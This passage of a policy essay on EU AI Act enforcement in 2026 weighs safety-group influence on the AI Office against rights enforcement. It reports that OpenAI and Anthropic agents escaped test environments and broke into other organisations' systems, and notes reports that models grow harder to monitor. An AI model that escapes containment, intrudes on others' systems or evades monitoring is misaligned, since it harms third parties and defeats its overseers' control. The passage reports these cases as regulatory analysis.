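| November | Draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment | Rights groups |
| 2 December | Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images begins, with draft guidelines | Rights groups |
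| 2 December | Requests to Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, under the Digital Services Act | Rights groups |

The AI Office's August requests for information look like the work of an ordinary regulator. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. Companies whose models pose systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. Before August, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative and had seen little sign of zeal.

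The October requests came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped, and asked whether anyone in the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Safety groups had warned about this kind of event for years, but an official need not be an effective altruist to ask a company why its software broke into someone else's computers. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and the Code includes loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, so an office staffed by data-protection lawyers would have had to ask most of the same questions.

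The discussion of monitoring and recursive self-improvement is a better sign of influence, because those subjects come from research on catastrophic risk. But the scientific panel, which the Commission appointed openly, is enough to explain why they were discussed. The safety side's influence through the panel is on the public record, and any further influence through officials' private ties is still a guess.

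The office has also moved more slowly than the safety groups want. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted in early October that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised an open letter to the EU's heads of government, which two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported. According to Uuk's next account, they wanted the office to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also complained that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for officials who could verify those claims. Campaigners rarely say that a regulator has done enough, so the letter is only modest evidence that the safety groups do not control the office.

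By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers.

Some lawyers dispute whether the Act allows such a case, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes might still count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A broad research exemption would leave out much of the period before release that most worries safety groups.

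### Whether rights enforcement has suffered

The Commission has acted on harms to individuals in the same months. The AI Office worked with the Fundamental Rights Agency on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, the rights groups' main gain in the Act. Organisations can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027 and will have to use the final version when the duty starts in December 2027.

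The amendment's bans on AI tools for making abusive sexual images took effect on 2 December. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the AI Office will share enforcement and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Rights groups can test the office directly by using its online tool to file complaints about the systems it supervises. Also on 2 December, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta whether their app stores, search engine and platforms were helping people find such apps.

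The Commission sent those requests under the Digital Services Act, which it is also using against X after users had the Grok chatbot make sexual images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it already has. Her doubts are about the Commission's enforcement of platform law, which is not the responsibility of the AI Office's safety unit.

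Most of what rights groups want enforced lies outside the AI Office's safety unit. National regulators supervise police and border systems, and a separate unit in the AI Office handles regulation and compliance. Lawmakers, not officials, postponed the high-risk duties until the end of 2027, so there is little to enforce yet on hiring or welfare software. Hungary's use of facial recognition at Pride events is a harder case, because the ban campaigners cite is already in force. But the safety unit was set up to work on models, and it is hard to see how its views on catastrophic risk would have stopped the Commission from confronting the Hungarian government.

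Discrimination by the most capable models themselves is one area where safety priorities could still crowd out rights. The Code lets each company decide whether that risk is systemic, and the AI Office can challenge the decision. In November the scientific panel discussed five areas of future work. Four were cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and evaluation methods. The fifth combined harmful manipulation with "socio-technical risks", the closest item on the list to discrimination.

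The office does not seem to have announced that it has questioned any model provider about discrimination. It may have asked in private, since the August requests covered the duties on systemic risk. If it hasn't, the reason could be the staff's interests, or that no discrimination scandal has been as big as the one over the escaped agents. Since August the office has had the power to ask a provider why it decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk, and publishing such a request would partly answer Bertuzzi's question.
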